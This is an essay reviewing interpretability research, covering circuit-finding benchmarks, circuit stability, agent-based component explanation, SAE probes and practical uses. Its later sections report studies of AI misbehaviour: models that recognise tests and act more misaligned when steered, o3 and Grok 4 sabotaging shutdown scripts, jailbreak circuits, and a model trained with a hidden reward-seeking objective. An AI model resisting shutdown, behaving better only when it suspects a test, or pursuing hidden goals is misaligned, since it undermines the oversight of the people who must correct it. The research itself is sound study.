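On IOI, the best methods now score so close to zero that a difference of 0.01 hardly matters. The science questions leave more room for improvement, and until MIB nobody had run causal experiments on how language models answer them. An advantage of doing without reference answers is that researchers can test a method on a task no one has explained.

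The rankings still depend on the ablation. Methods that used contrasting prompts to find circuits did better than those that used averages, which Mueller and colleagues expected because MIB also tests circuits with contrasting prompts. Seth and colleagues' *CircuitKIT* (2026) warns that changing the ablation can reverse the order of discovery methods. A good score also shows only that a circuit reproduces the chosen behaviour, not what each component does.

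MIB's other track comes closer to that question, but it relies on work done by hand. Researchers propose an algorithm with named variables and look for where the model stores each one. For addition, one variable is whether to carry a 1; 17 + 25 has a carry and 30 + 47 doesn't. If a method has found where the model stores the carry, replacing the activations there with those from 30 + 47 should make the model answer 17 + 25 with 32 instead of 42. A computer can check this for thousands of pairs, but a person had to come up with the carry variable. For IOI, the baseline experiments searched only the attention heads that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand.

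### How much depends on the sample

An algorithm can find different circuits from different samples of prompts, which also makes it harder to compare its results with a reference. Méloux and colleagues measured this variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, using the IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

They first patched connections in GPT-2 small without approximation. Even then, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts of the same kind was about half the mean effect. When they used EAP to estimate the same effects, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

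They then created 100 new datasets for each task by drawing prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and ran the whole search on each one. Pairs of the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56, which means that two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72. Overlap was higher with new prompts from the same source (0.79) and with paraphrased prompts (0.80). Oddly, new prompts made less difference than reusing old ones. Part of the reason may be that random draws with repeats leave out about 37% of the original prompts, so each search has less information.

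The search settings mattered even more. In the instruction-trained Llama model, changing how EAP-IG combines scores and what it patches in could reduce the overlap with the most typical greater-than circuit to 0.09. But these circuits had only 10 to 33 connections, so changing a few of them greatly affects the overlap. On IOI, the circuits had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so it isn't very surprising that they also differed from one another.

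Better algorithms can remove some of this variation, but not all of it. Any search for one circuit that covers many prompts has to estimate each connection's effect on each prompt, combine the estimates over a limited sample, and decide which connections to keep. An exact method removes the approximation error. More prompts make the average more precise, since

error of the average ≈ standard deviation / √n

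If a connection's measured importance varies across prompts with a standard deviation of half the mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives an error of about 5%, and averaging over 10,000 gives 0.5%. But no search method can remove the variation itself, because the connection matters more on some prompts than on others. Some connections will also lie close to whatever cut-off the researchers choose, so a small change in the data will add or remove them.

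A person working by hand also has to average over a sample and choose a cut-off, so a published circuit is also just one of several results that the same procedure could have produced. It makes little sense to expect an algorithm's results to match that circuit more closely than they match each other.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets exceeds 0.8. Failing this test would be a useful warning, but it could be harmless if the connections that change perform the same function. Makou and colleagues recommend running the search several times and keeping the connections found in most runs.

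### An agent that explains the components

*S^3martCirc* (September 2026) reports that people still usually work out the components' roles by hand, and proposes measuring them numerically instead. Haklay and colleagues tried to automate the explanation itself, using an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1.

The agent studied components from six published circuits: IOI in GPT-2 small and in Pythia-160M, greater-than, acronyms, coloured objects and entity tracking. For each component, it received 20 example prompts and some initial measurements. It could then inspect attention patterns, patch activations, and use the logit lens, which shows what words the model would favour if it turned an intermediate result directly into a prediction. In each round, the agent proposed several hypotheses and designed experiments to distinguish them, often writing new prompts. It averaged 14 tool calls per component.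 Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions.

The researchers measured agreement with the published analyses in three ways. Suppose the original paper put heads a, b and c in one group and d and e in another, while the agent put a and b in one group and c, d and e in another.

- Component functionality accuracy measures the individual descriptions. A judge model, GPT-5, matches each one to the published role it fits best, and the score is the share of components it matches to the right role.
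- Cluster functionality accuracy measures the group descriptions. If the judge matches both of the agent's groups to the corresponding published ones, the agent is right about both heads in one group and two of the three in the other, for an average of 83%.
- Component assignment accuracy ignores the descriptions and compares only the groupings. With the groups paired up as well as possible, four of the five heads are in the right place, which gives 80%.

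The agent agreed with the experts fairly well, but no better than a one-shot baseline, in which Claude received a fixed set of measurements and described the component without running experiments. The agent's experiments may add little, or the score may not measure what they add. Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to doubt the score.

Sometimes the published label was doubtful. Researchers had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent couldn't consistently find that pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 samples of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label could still be right for IOI sentences, but it isn't a good description of what the head does in general.

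The entity-tracking circuit has a larger problem. In it, 40 heads are labelled "value fetchers", meaning that they find the object in the box the question asks about and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 prompts, and 28 of them attended most to the right object on fewer than half the prompts. For five heads, the word the output favoured most was a wrong object on more than half the prompts. Since the prompts list several objects, a head that picks the right one 30% of the time may still contribute something. But an agent that described these heads accurately could lose marks for contradicting the label.

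The agent also makes mistakes that the score can fail to reflect. It described head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, a Name Mover, as a mechanism for identifying the human recipient of an action. A judge could easily match this to the published role, since the head does attend to the recipient and promote that name. But Wang and colleagues had shown by path patching that the S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Movers away from the wrong name. The agent studied each head separately and had no path-patching tool, so it attributed the choice of name to one head, though that choice also depends on several others.

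### Answers from memory

One of the answers was also in Opus 4.1's training data. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the IOI circuit without giving it any tools, it named all three Name Movers and all four S-Inhibition Heads by layer and number, but it listed five Duplicate Token Heads where the IOI paper has three. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit.

This would have been easy to miss because Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions used different terms from the original paper. For entity tracking, it said it didn't know the circuit but still guessed an algorithm much like the published one. Because there are few well-known circuits and the kinds of head in them are familiar, a model can often guess a plausible role for a head without doing any experiments.

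To find out whether Claude was relying on memory, the researchers scrambled the measurements it received. They mixed each real result with a randomly rearranged copy:

noisy result = (1 − α) · real result + α · rearranged result

Claude's accuracy held up until α was about 0.7 and then fell substantially. The noise should have made little difference if Claude had only been repeating what it remembered, so it did use the experiments. The steady accuracy below 0.7 is harder to interpret. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on "Mary". At α = 0.7, "Mary" still gets at least 0.24, while some random word gets about 0.56. The random word differs from prompt to prompt, so someone comparing several prompts could still spot the real pattern. Claude may have done this, or it may have used its memory to fill in what the noise had hidden.

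### Testing groups by swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also tried to evaluate the agent's groups without published answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They exchanged the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) and, separately, those that determine what it writes (OV). The distance between two heads is the average effect of the two swaps:

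distance = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the model's predicted probabilities change. They then calculated a silhouette score for each grouping. For one head, this is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other heads in its own group and b its average distance to those in the nearest other group. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a high score means that the groups are clearly separate. The test applies to attention heads, and Haklay and colleagues report it for five of the six circuits:

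| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

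The experts' groupings scored higher than the agent's average on every circuit, though only barely on the coloured objects circuit. This is good evidence that the experts' labels capture something real, since the test doesn't use them. On three circuits, the agent's best run beat the experts. Because the score needs no reference answer, researchers could run an agent many times and keep the best grouping, even for a circuit nobody has explained.

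But the experts' scores are low for a scale that goes up to 1. Their groups may not be very distinct, or swapping may be a crude test. Two heads in different layers could do the same job but fail when swapped because they receive different inputs. The test also can't detect a false description if the grouping is right. It was designed to avoid hand-made answers, but Haklay and colleagues still needed them to validate it. They checked whether the score rose with agreement with the experts' groups, and found a clear relationship for IOI in GPT-2 small but almost none for IOI in Pythia-160M.

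### Newer systems

Models far stronger than Opus 4.1 now exist and may design better experiments, so the tie with the one-shot baseline could well be out of date. But memorisation may also have become worse. Haklay and colleagues' paper lists the components and roles of the published circuits, so a model trained on it could have memorised all the reference answers.

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) automates the search differently, using reinforcement learning to train a small network to remove connections from GPT-2 small while preserving a behaviour. The network is not a language model, so the papers can't have been in its training data. Khadka trained it on twelve variants of IOI, greater-than and docstring completion, then used it to search for circuits for seven other behaviours without further training. To make the search manageable, Khadka first used EAP-IG to narrow the model down to 3,000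 connections.

For the six new behaviours whose components other researchers had named, the circuits included most or all of those components, including all seven for choosing "he" or "she" and seven of eight for acronyms. However, these circuits had between 480 and 1,175 connections, enough to include many of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and extra heads don't lower the count of named components. In a direct comparison, ACDC found smaller circuits for nine of the ten behaviours, although it had to start each search from scratch.

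Khadka cites the recovery of hand-found components as evidence that the circuits are real and not just a way of earning reward, because people had found those components without using that reward. He tested only GPT-2 small, which he describes as the model for which such reference circuits exist. Three years after ACDC, researchers still use hand-built studies to check new search methods, and a shortage of these studies is partly why the testing stays on a very small model.

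### New circuits that no model has read

Agents greatly reduce the labour of hand-built studies. Haklay and colleagues' system carried out about 450 component analyses, each of which would once have taken a person a lot of time. Researchers could let an agent propose a role for every component, then concentrate on those where repeated runs give different answers or a prediction based on the agent's description fails. This further weakens the objection that such studies take too much labour.

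The same agents also create a need for new studies. IOI is now a poor test of whether an AI system can work out a circuit, because the system may recall the published answer. MIB keeps some prompts private, with names that don't appear in the public data, but this doesn't help when the circuit is well known. Yet another study of a small grammatical task may teach researchers little about language models, but if it is kept unpublished, it could show whether an agent can be trusted with circuits nobody has checked.

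Artificial models can supply part of what is needed, since developers can train as many as they like with new circuits that no one has described. For natural models, several groups could each study a few new behaviours, ideally in something larger than GPT-2 small, and withhold the results. The labels would have to be better than the existing ones, and each should come with the experiments behind it, the prompts on which it fails, and a record of where two researchers working independently disagreed. Agents could then get credit for predicting the results of new interventions, so that a correct description wouldn't be marked wrong because the label was mistaken. The collection would become much less useful once it was published, so researchers would have to keep replacing it.

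## Does knowing a circuit help with practical tasks?

Better reference answers could show that a circuit is correct, but a correct circuit may still be useless. Google DeepMind's team gave up on full reverse-engineering partly because simple methods kept working on practical problems. None of the three main examples in its post involved tracing a circuit.

### Steering a model that suspects a test

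Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes tests that include 100 invented scenarios designed to tempt a model to misbehave, for example with a chance to delete incriminating files unnoticed. Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, misbehaved in none of them. But more than 80% of the time it wrote that the scenario looked like a test, so it might not behave as well in real use.

A team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned actions rose to roughly 8%. Google DeepMind treats this work as a good example of useful research. By DeepMind's account, the best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it despite the field's extensive work on them.

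The researchers tried 14 vectors. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, for instance

v = activation("The following is a fictional scenario.") − activation("The following is a real scenario.")

measured at the last token. They then replaced the activation x at every token with x − αv, and adjusted the strength α by trial and error until the effect was large but the text still made sense.

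Every vector made the model mention tests less often, but only some led to misaligned actions, usually at a rate between 0% and 5% and at most 8–9%. Ten randomly chosen features led to no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model does not alone explain the effect.

The 8% is therefore real, but DeepMind goes too far in saying that the original tests "were measuring evaluation awareness" and not alignment. With 100 prompts, the 8% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, and it was the highest of 14 results. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without any steering. Steering produced one or a few misaligned actions in 50 trials in a second set of tests, on sabotaging research, and none in a third, on financial crimes. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests and partly because it really improved.

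The claim about the best method is also hard to confirm because Anthropic's written account doesn't rank the vectors on the 100 scenarios. For longer simulated conversations, it highlights one sparse autoencoder feature and one prompt-pair vector that increased several kinds of bad behaviour. Lindsey commented on a draft of DeepMind's post, so the DeepMind team may have known more than the system card includes. Either way, the features had no clear advantage over a vector that anyone with access to the model can compute from two sentences.

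A circuit might still have helped with the interpretation. Anthropic's researchers don't know how evaluation awareness affects behaviour, and they suggest circuit-finding to learn more. They could not rule out that the vectors also contain something about ethics. In that case, subtracting them would itself make the model behave less ethically, and the 8% would overstate how much misbehaviour the tests had missed. Tracing how signs of a test lead the model to refuse could help settle this.

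In its assessment of the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did, though with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

### Sparse autoencoders and simpler probes

DeepMind had expected sparse autoencoders to help with classification. An ordinary linear probe computes a score directly from a model's activations x, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) probe uses the activations aᵢ of a few learned features:

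ordinary probe: score = w · x + b

SAE probe: score = Σ wᵢaᵢ + b

If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature represents harmful intent, a probe built on it should keep working on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, where an ordinary probe might fail because it relies on accidental patterns in its training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind tested this and found that the SAE probes did worse than ordinary ones, which also take little compute. As a result, they cut back their basic research on SAEs.

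*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and Engels, 2025) tested SAE probes in conditions that should favour them, such as scarce data, mislabelled examples and rare categories. The SAE probes did better than ordinary methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods gave no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers say that promising results repeatedly fooled them at first, and that the gains disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline. The DeepMind team mentions one partial exception, a classifier for personal information, where SAE features seemed to do better overall but did worse on English text.

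One reason may be that the features are often wrong. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data.

These results don't count directly against hand-built circuits, since the IOI and greater-than studies used no learned features. They matter more for attribution graphs, which are built with transcoders, because DeepMind found that transcoders have similar strengths and weaknesses to sparse autoencoders. DeepMind still considers sparse autoencoders a powerful way to discover things nobody thought to look for. If researchers already know what they are looking for, it recommends building a dataset and training a probe.

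### Shutdown resistance

The third example comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, a model works through maths problems in a computer terminal and learns that the machine will shut down when the model asks for the next problem. The model can disable the shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs, which could look like an instinct for self-preservation.

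Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigated Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown without needing access to the model's internals. The researchers read the reasoning that the model wrote before acting, and saw that it treated finishing the problems as its main goal. When they changed the prompt to state that shutdown took priority, the resistance vanished. This result is important evidence because it tests the explanation without relying on the model's own account of its reasons.

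The same remedy has not worked on every model. Palisade told models that allowing shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction", but Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that thirteen models differed substantially in their resistance across more than 100,000 trials. Surprisingly, the models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions.

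An unclear instruction therefore explains Gemini's behaviour, but probably not all of Grok's. The remaining cases would be a better test for circuit analysis, since a simple method has already failed to explain them. But the developers haven't released these models' weights, so outside researchers can't trace their circuits.

It clearly makes sense to try simple methods first. But none of the three examples compared them with a circuit method, so we can't tell from these examples how well a circuit-level account would have worked.

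### From induction heads to new architectures

The Stanford researcher Christopher Potts thinks critics overlook interpretability's practical successes. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) says the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, such as H3 and BASED. State space models carry a fixed-size summary forward through the text instead of looking back at every earlier word, so they need less computation than transformers on long texts.

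The claim holds up well for H3, which Fu, Dao and colleagues introduced in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). They wanted to know why state space models were worse than transformers at language, so they tested them on two artificial tasks. In the first, named after induction heads, the model must recall which token followed a marker earlier in the sequence. In the second, associative recall, the model sees many pairs of tokens and must then produce the partner of a given token. Existing state space models did poorly because they were bad at remembering particular earlier tokens and comparing tokens across the sequence.

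The designers added a mechanism for each. One part of H3 can store recent tokens, and a multiplication step compares them with later ones. Previous token heads and induction heads work together in a similar way. H3's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, came within 0.4 points of a transformer's.

BASED, a 2024 architecture, is less directly connected to circuit research. It also focuses on the ability to recall earlier tokens, but it builds on later work showing that weak associative recall accounts for much of the performance gap between transformers and some architectures that need less compute. BASED combines a low-compute approximation of attention with exact attention over a short window.

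It's hard to say how much credit the work on induction heads deserves for H3. Researchers had used associative recall to test neural networks' memory since at least 2014, so H3's designers might have found the same weakness anyway. But that work gave them a good reason to think that recall matters for ordinary language, and an idea of how transformers do it. The credit doesn't extend to studies like IOI, because researchers found induction heads in a different way.

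Potts concedes that he has no comparable success to report in AI safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit behind the sycophancy. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for the long term.

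### Removing a misleading cue

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) contains one of the best examples of a circuit used directly as a tool. Marks, Rager and colleagues trained a classifier on activations from Pythia-70M to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. On balanced data, it identified the profession correctly only about 62% of the time, but its predictions matched the person's gender 87% of the time.

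An algorithm found the features that most affected the classifier. A person then looked at each one and ablated those that seemed to concern gender. This raised accuracy at predicting profession to just over 88%, and retraining the classifier raised it to 93%. Training on balanced data, which the method never used, gave the same accuracy. A rival method based on keywords chosen by people reached about 83%.

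Researchers later found that a much simpler method, deleting gendered words such as "she" from the biographies, also does well on this task. That method requires someone to know that gender is the problem, so the circuit would be more valuable if it revealed a cue nobody suspected. But Kantamneni and Engels found that ordinary probes can help identify misleading cues too.

DeepMind supervised a project on a similar problem, in which every training example contained an unwanted cue and the researchers were not allowed to change the data. They stopped the model from learning the cue by removing certain directions from its activations during training. This required access to the model's internals but not knowledge of a circuit.

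### Compression and fine-tuning

The 2026 toolkit CircuitKIT lets people use circuits for seven practical tasks. Seth and colleagues compared circuit-based methods with simpler ones on three of these tasks under matched conditions, which makes their study unusually informative.

They first pruned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by removing 30% of its attention heads and MLP blocks, and measured how much of its accuracy on yes-or-no questions it kept. Each method decided which parts were least important. These are some of the results:

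| Method for choosing what to remove | Uses a circuit? | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor | No | 103% |
| IBCircuit | Yes | 99% |
| EAP-GP | Yes | 93% |
| EAP | Yes | 87% |
| EAP-IG | Yes | 57% |
| Random | No | 52% |
| CD-T | Yes | 50% |
| Smallest weights | No | 50% |

The Taylor method estimates how much removing a part of the model would increase its errors, without explaining how the model works. It did slightly better than the best circuit method. The original accuracy was 75.5%, so keeping half of it means an accuracy of about 38%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

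The second application was quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights at lower precision. The researchers used circuits to decide which components to keep at higher precision. This was not significantly worse than treating all components alike, but it was not clearly better either.

They then fine-tuned models by updating only the 30% of each model that a circuit ranked as most important. The best of these models answered 69.7% of questions correctly, compared with 66.7% for one in which they had updated a random 30%. With only 300 test questions, this 3-point difference could easily be chance. Across 16 combinations of method and model, circuits did no better on average than random selection.

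The pruning figures come from one model, one task and one run, though Seth and colleagues report qualitatively similar results on a second model and a second task. The circuits also came from algorithms, with no explanation of what each component does, so the comparison tests only whether a ranking of components is useful.

### Detecting jailbreaks

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) looked for a circuit that makes Llama-2-7B-chat comply with such prompts. They ablated the circuit while the model produced the first token of its answer, then let the intact model continue.

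In the best setting, the model refused 80% of general jailbreak prompts, compared with 30% when the researchers inserted a random first token. On prompts about hacking and theft, the figures were 48% and 28%. These are refusal rates, although the paper's title suggests detection rates. Mehrbod and colleagues didn't test harmless prompts, and a model that refused everything would score 100%. This is a serious concern because they also observed that the ablated model tended to give almost the same output every time.

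A random token is also a weak baseline. A linear probe would have been a better comparison, since Smith and colleagues had found that such probes detect harmful intent well. The study gives no evidence that a circuit detects jailbreaks better than a much simpler classifier.

### What a benchmark can measure

A circuit study can be useful as a tool, as a source of concepts for later designs, or as training for the people who do it. Benchmarks mainly measure how well it works as a tool. CircuitKIT's pruning test, for example, applies every method to the same task and compares the results.

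A benchmark run in 2022 could not have counted H3 as a benefit of studying induction heads, because H3 didn't exist until later that year. Historians of the field can trace who borrowed which idea, but they can't observe what would have happened without it. They are also more likely to examine discoveries that later work built on. It would be fairer to list all the circuit studies from a given year, follow what later researchers took from each, and do the same for a comparable set of studies that used simpler methods.

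Circuit case studies might also help train researchers. DeepMind says that its interpretability researchers' skills transfer well to other safety problems, especially forming hypotheses about confusing behaviour and designing experiments that could refute them. But they may not have learned those skills by tracing circuits. The team suspects that interpretability attracted safety researchers who already liked empirical science, and it acknowledges that the scientific mindset isn't unique to the field. To find out, someone would have to give new researchers different first projects and compare how they do on the same later problem.

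### Testing understanding directly

DeepMind answers the complaint that tasks are too narrow by pointing out that a task can test understanding. Its main example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic researchers trained a model to have the hidden goal of doing whatever it believed the automatic scoring systems used in training would reward, even when this was bad for users. Four teams then tried to discover the goal.

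Three teams succeeded. They could examine the model's weights and training data, and some used sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only prompt the model, and it failed. This shows that deeper access helps, but not whether the weights or the data helped, because the successful teams had both.

DeepMind also points out that a small part of the data consisted of obviously suspicious documents about the hidden goal, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. Ordinary semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, was also a good baseline. A developer worried about a real hidden goal might have no such documents to search. A version of the exercise without them would be harder and would better test whether knowledge of the model's internals helps.

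DeepMind asks for strong baselines mainly when researchers propose a new method. It only asks that an explanation of something relevant to safety make predictions that pass a test, so a good circuit study of a model's deception could meet that standard without improving any benchmark.

Some people still worry that judging interpretability by task scores will favour work that explains little. Studying a model's internals takes effort that researchers could otherwise spend on raising their method's score. If funding follows the scores, only research that beats the baselines will continue, whether or not it explains how the model works.

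Seth and colleagues' pruning results show that this can happen. Among ten methods of ranking components, those that found more faithful circuits under patching tended to prune worse, with a rank correlation of −0.78. This was the strongest such result in a larger set, and the relationship changed sign on other tasks.

A practical task can apparently confirm a finding without having guided the search for it. DeepMind uses the steering of Sonnet 4.5 to argue for practical tasks, but says the work began with someone wondering what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful during the research.

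### A fair comparison

To find out whether knowing a circuit helps, researchers should give several teams the same problem and the same amount of time and computing power, and let only some of them use a circuit-level account. Evaluation awareness in an open model would be a suitable problem because it matters for safety, simple methods have only partly solved it, and a circuit might answer a specific question about it.

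The teams would fall into three groups:

1. The first group may use prompts, the model's written reasoning, probes and steering vectors.
2. The second group may use all of these and also receives a circuit with an explanation of each component's role.
3. The third group receives a plausible but incorrect circuit of the same size.

The third group is a control, like CircuitKIT's random 30%. Without it, we couldn't tell whether the second group did better just because a diagram encourages people to run more experiments. All teams would have to reduce the model's awareness of tests without otherwise changing its behaviour, and predict what it does on new prompts. An independent person would write these prompts and include unusual ones.

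This comparison would show whether a circuit is helpful once someone has it. To find out whether it is worth making, a fourth group would have to trace the circuit within the same budget as everyone else. That group might lose on the first problem but gain later if the circuit is useful for others. If tracing it costs c hours and it saves s hours on each of n problems, the work pays off when

n · s > c

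If tracing a circuit takes 200 hours and knowing it saves 10 hours per problem, the circuit would have to help with more than 20 problems to save time overall. If an AI agent could trace the same circuit with 20 hours of human work, three problems would be enough.

Comparing human teams with and without a circuit would be expensive. If half the teams succeed without one and 80% succeed with one, researchers would need about 40 teams in each group to detect the difference reliably. They could instead run most of the comparison with AI agents, using a newly traced circuit that the agents can't have memorised, and then repeat it with a few human teams to check whether people benefit similarly.
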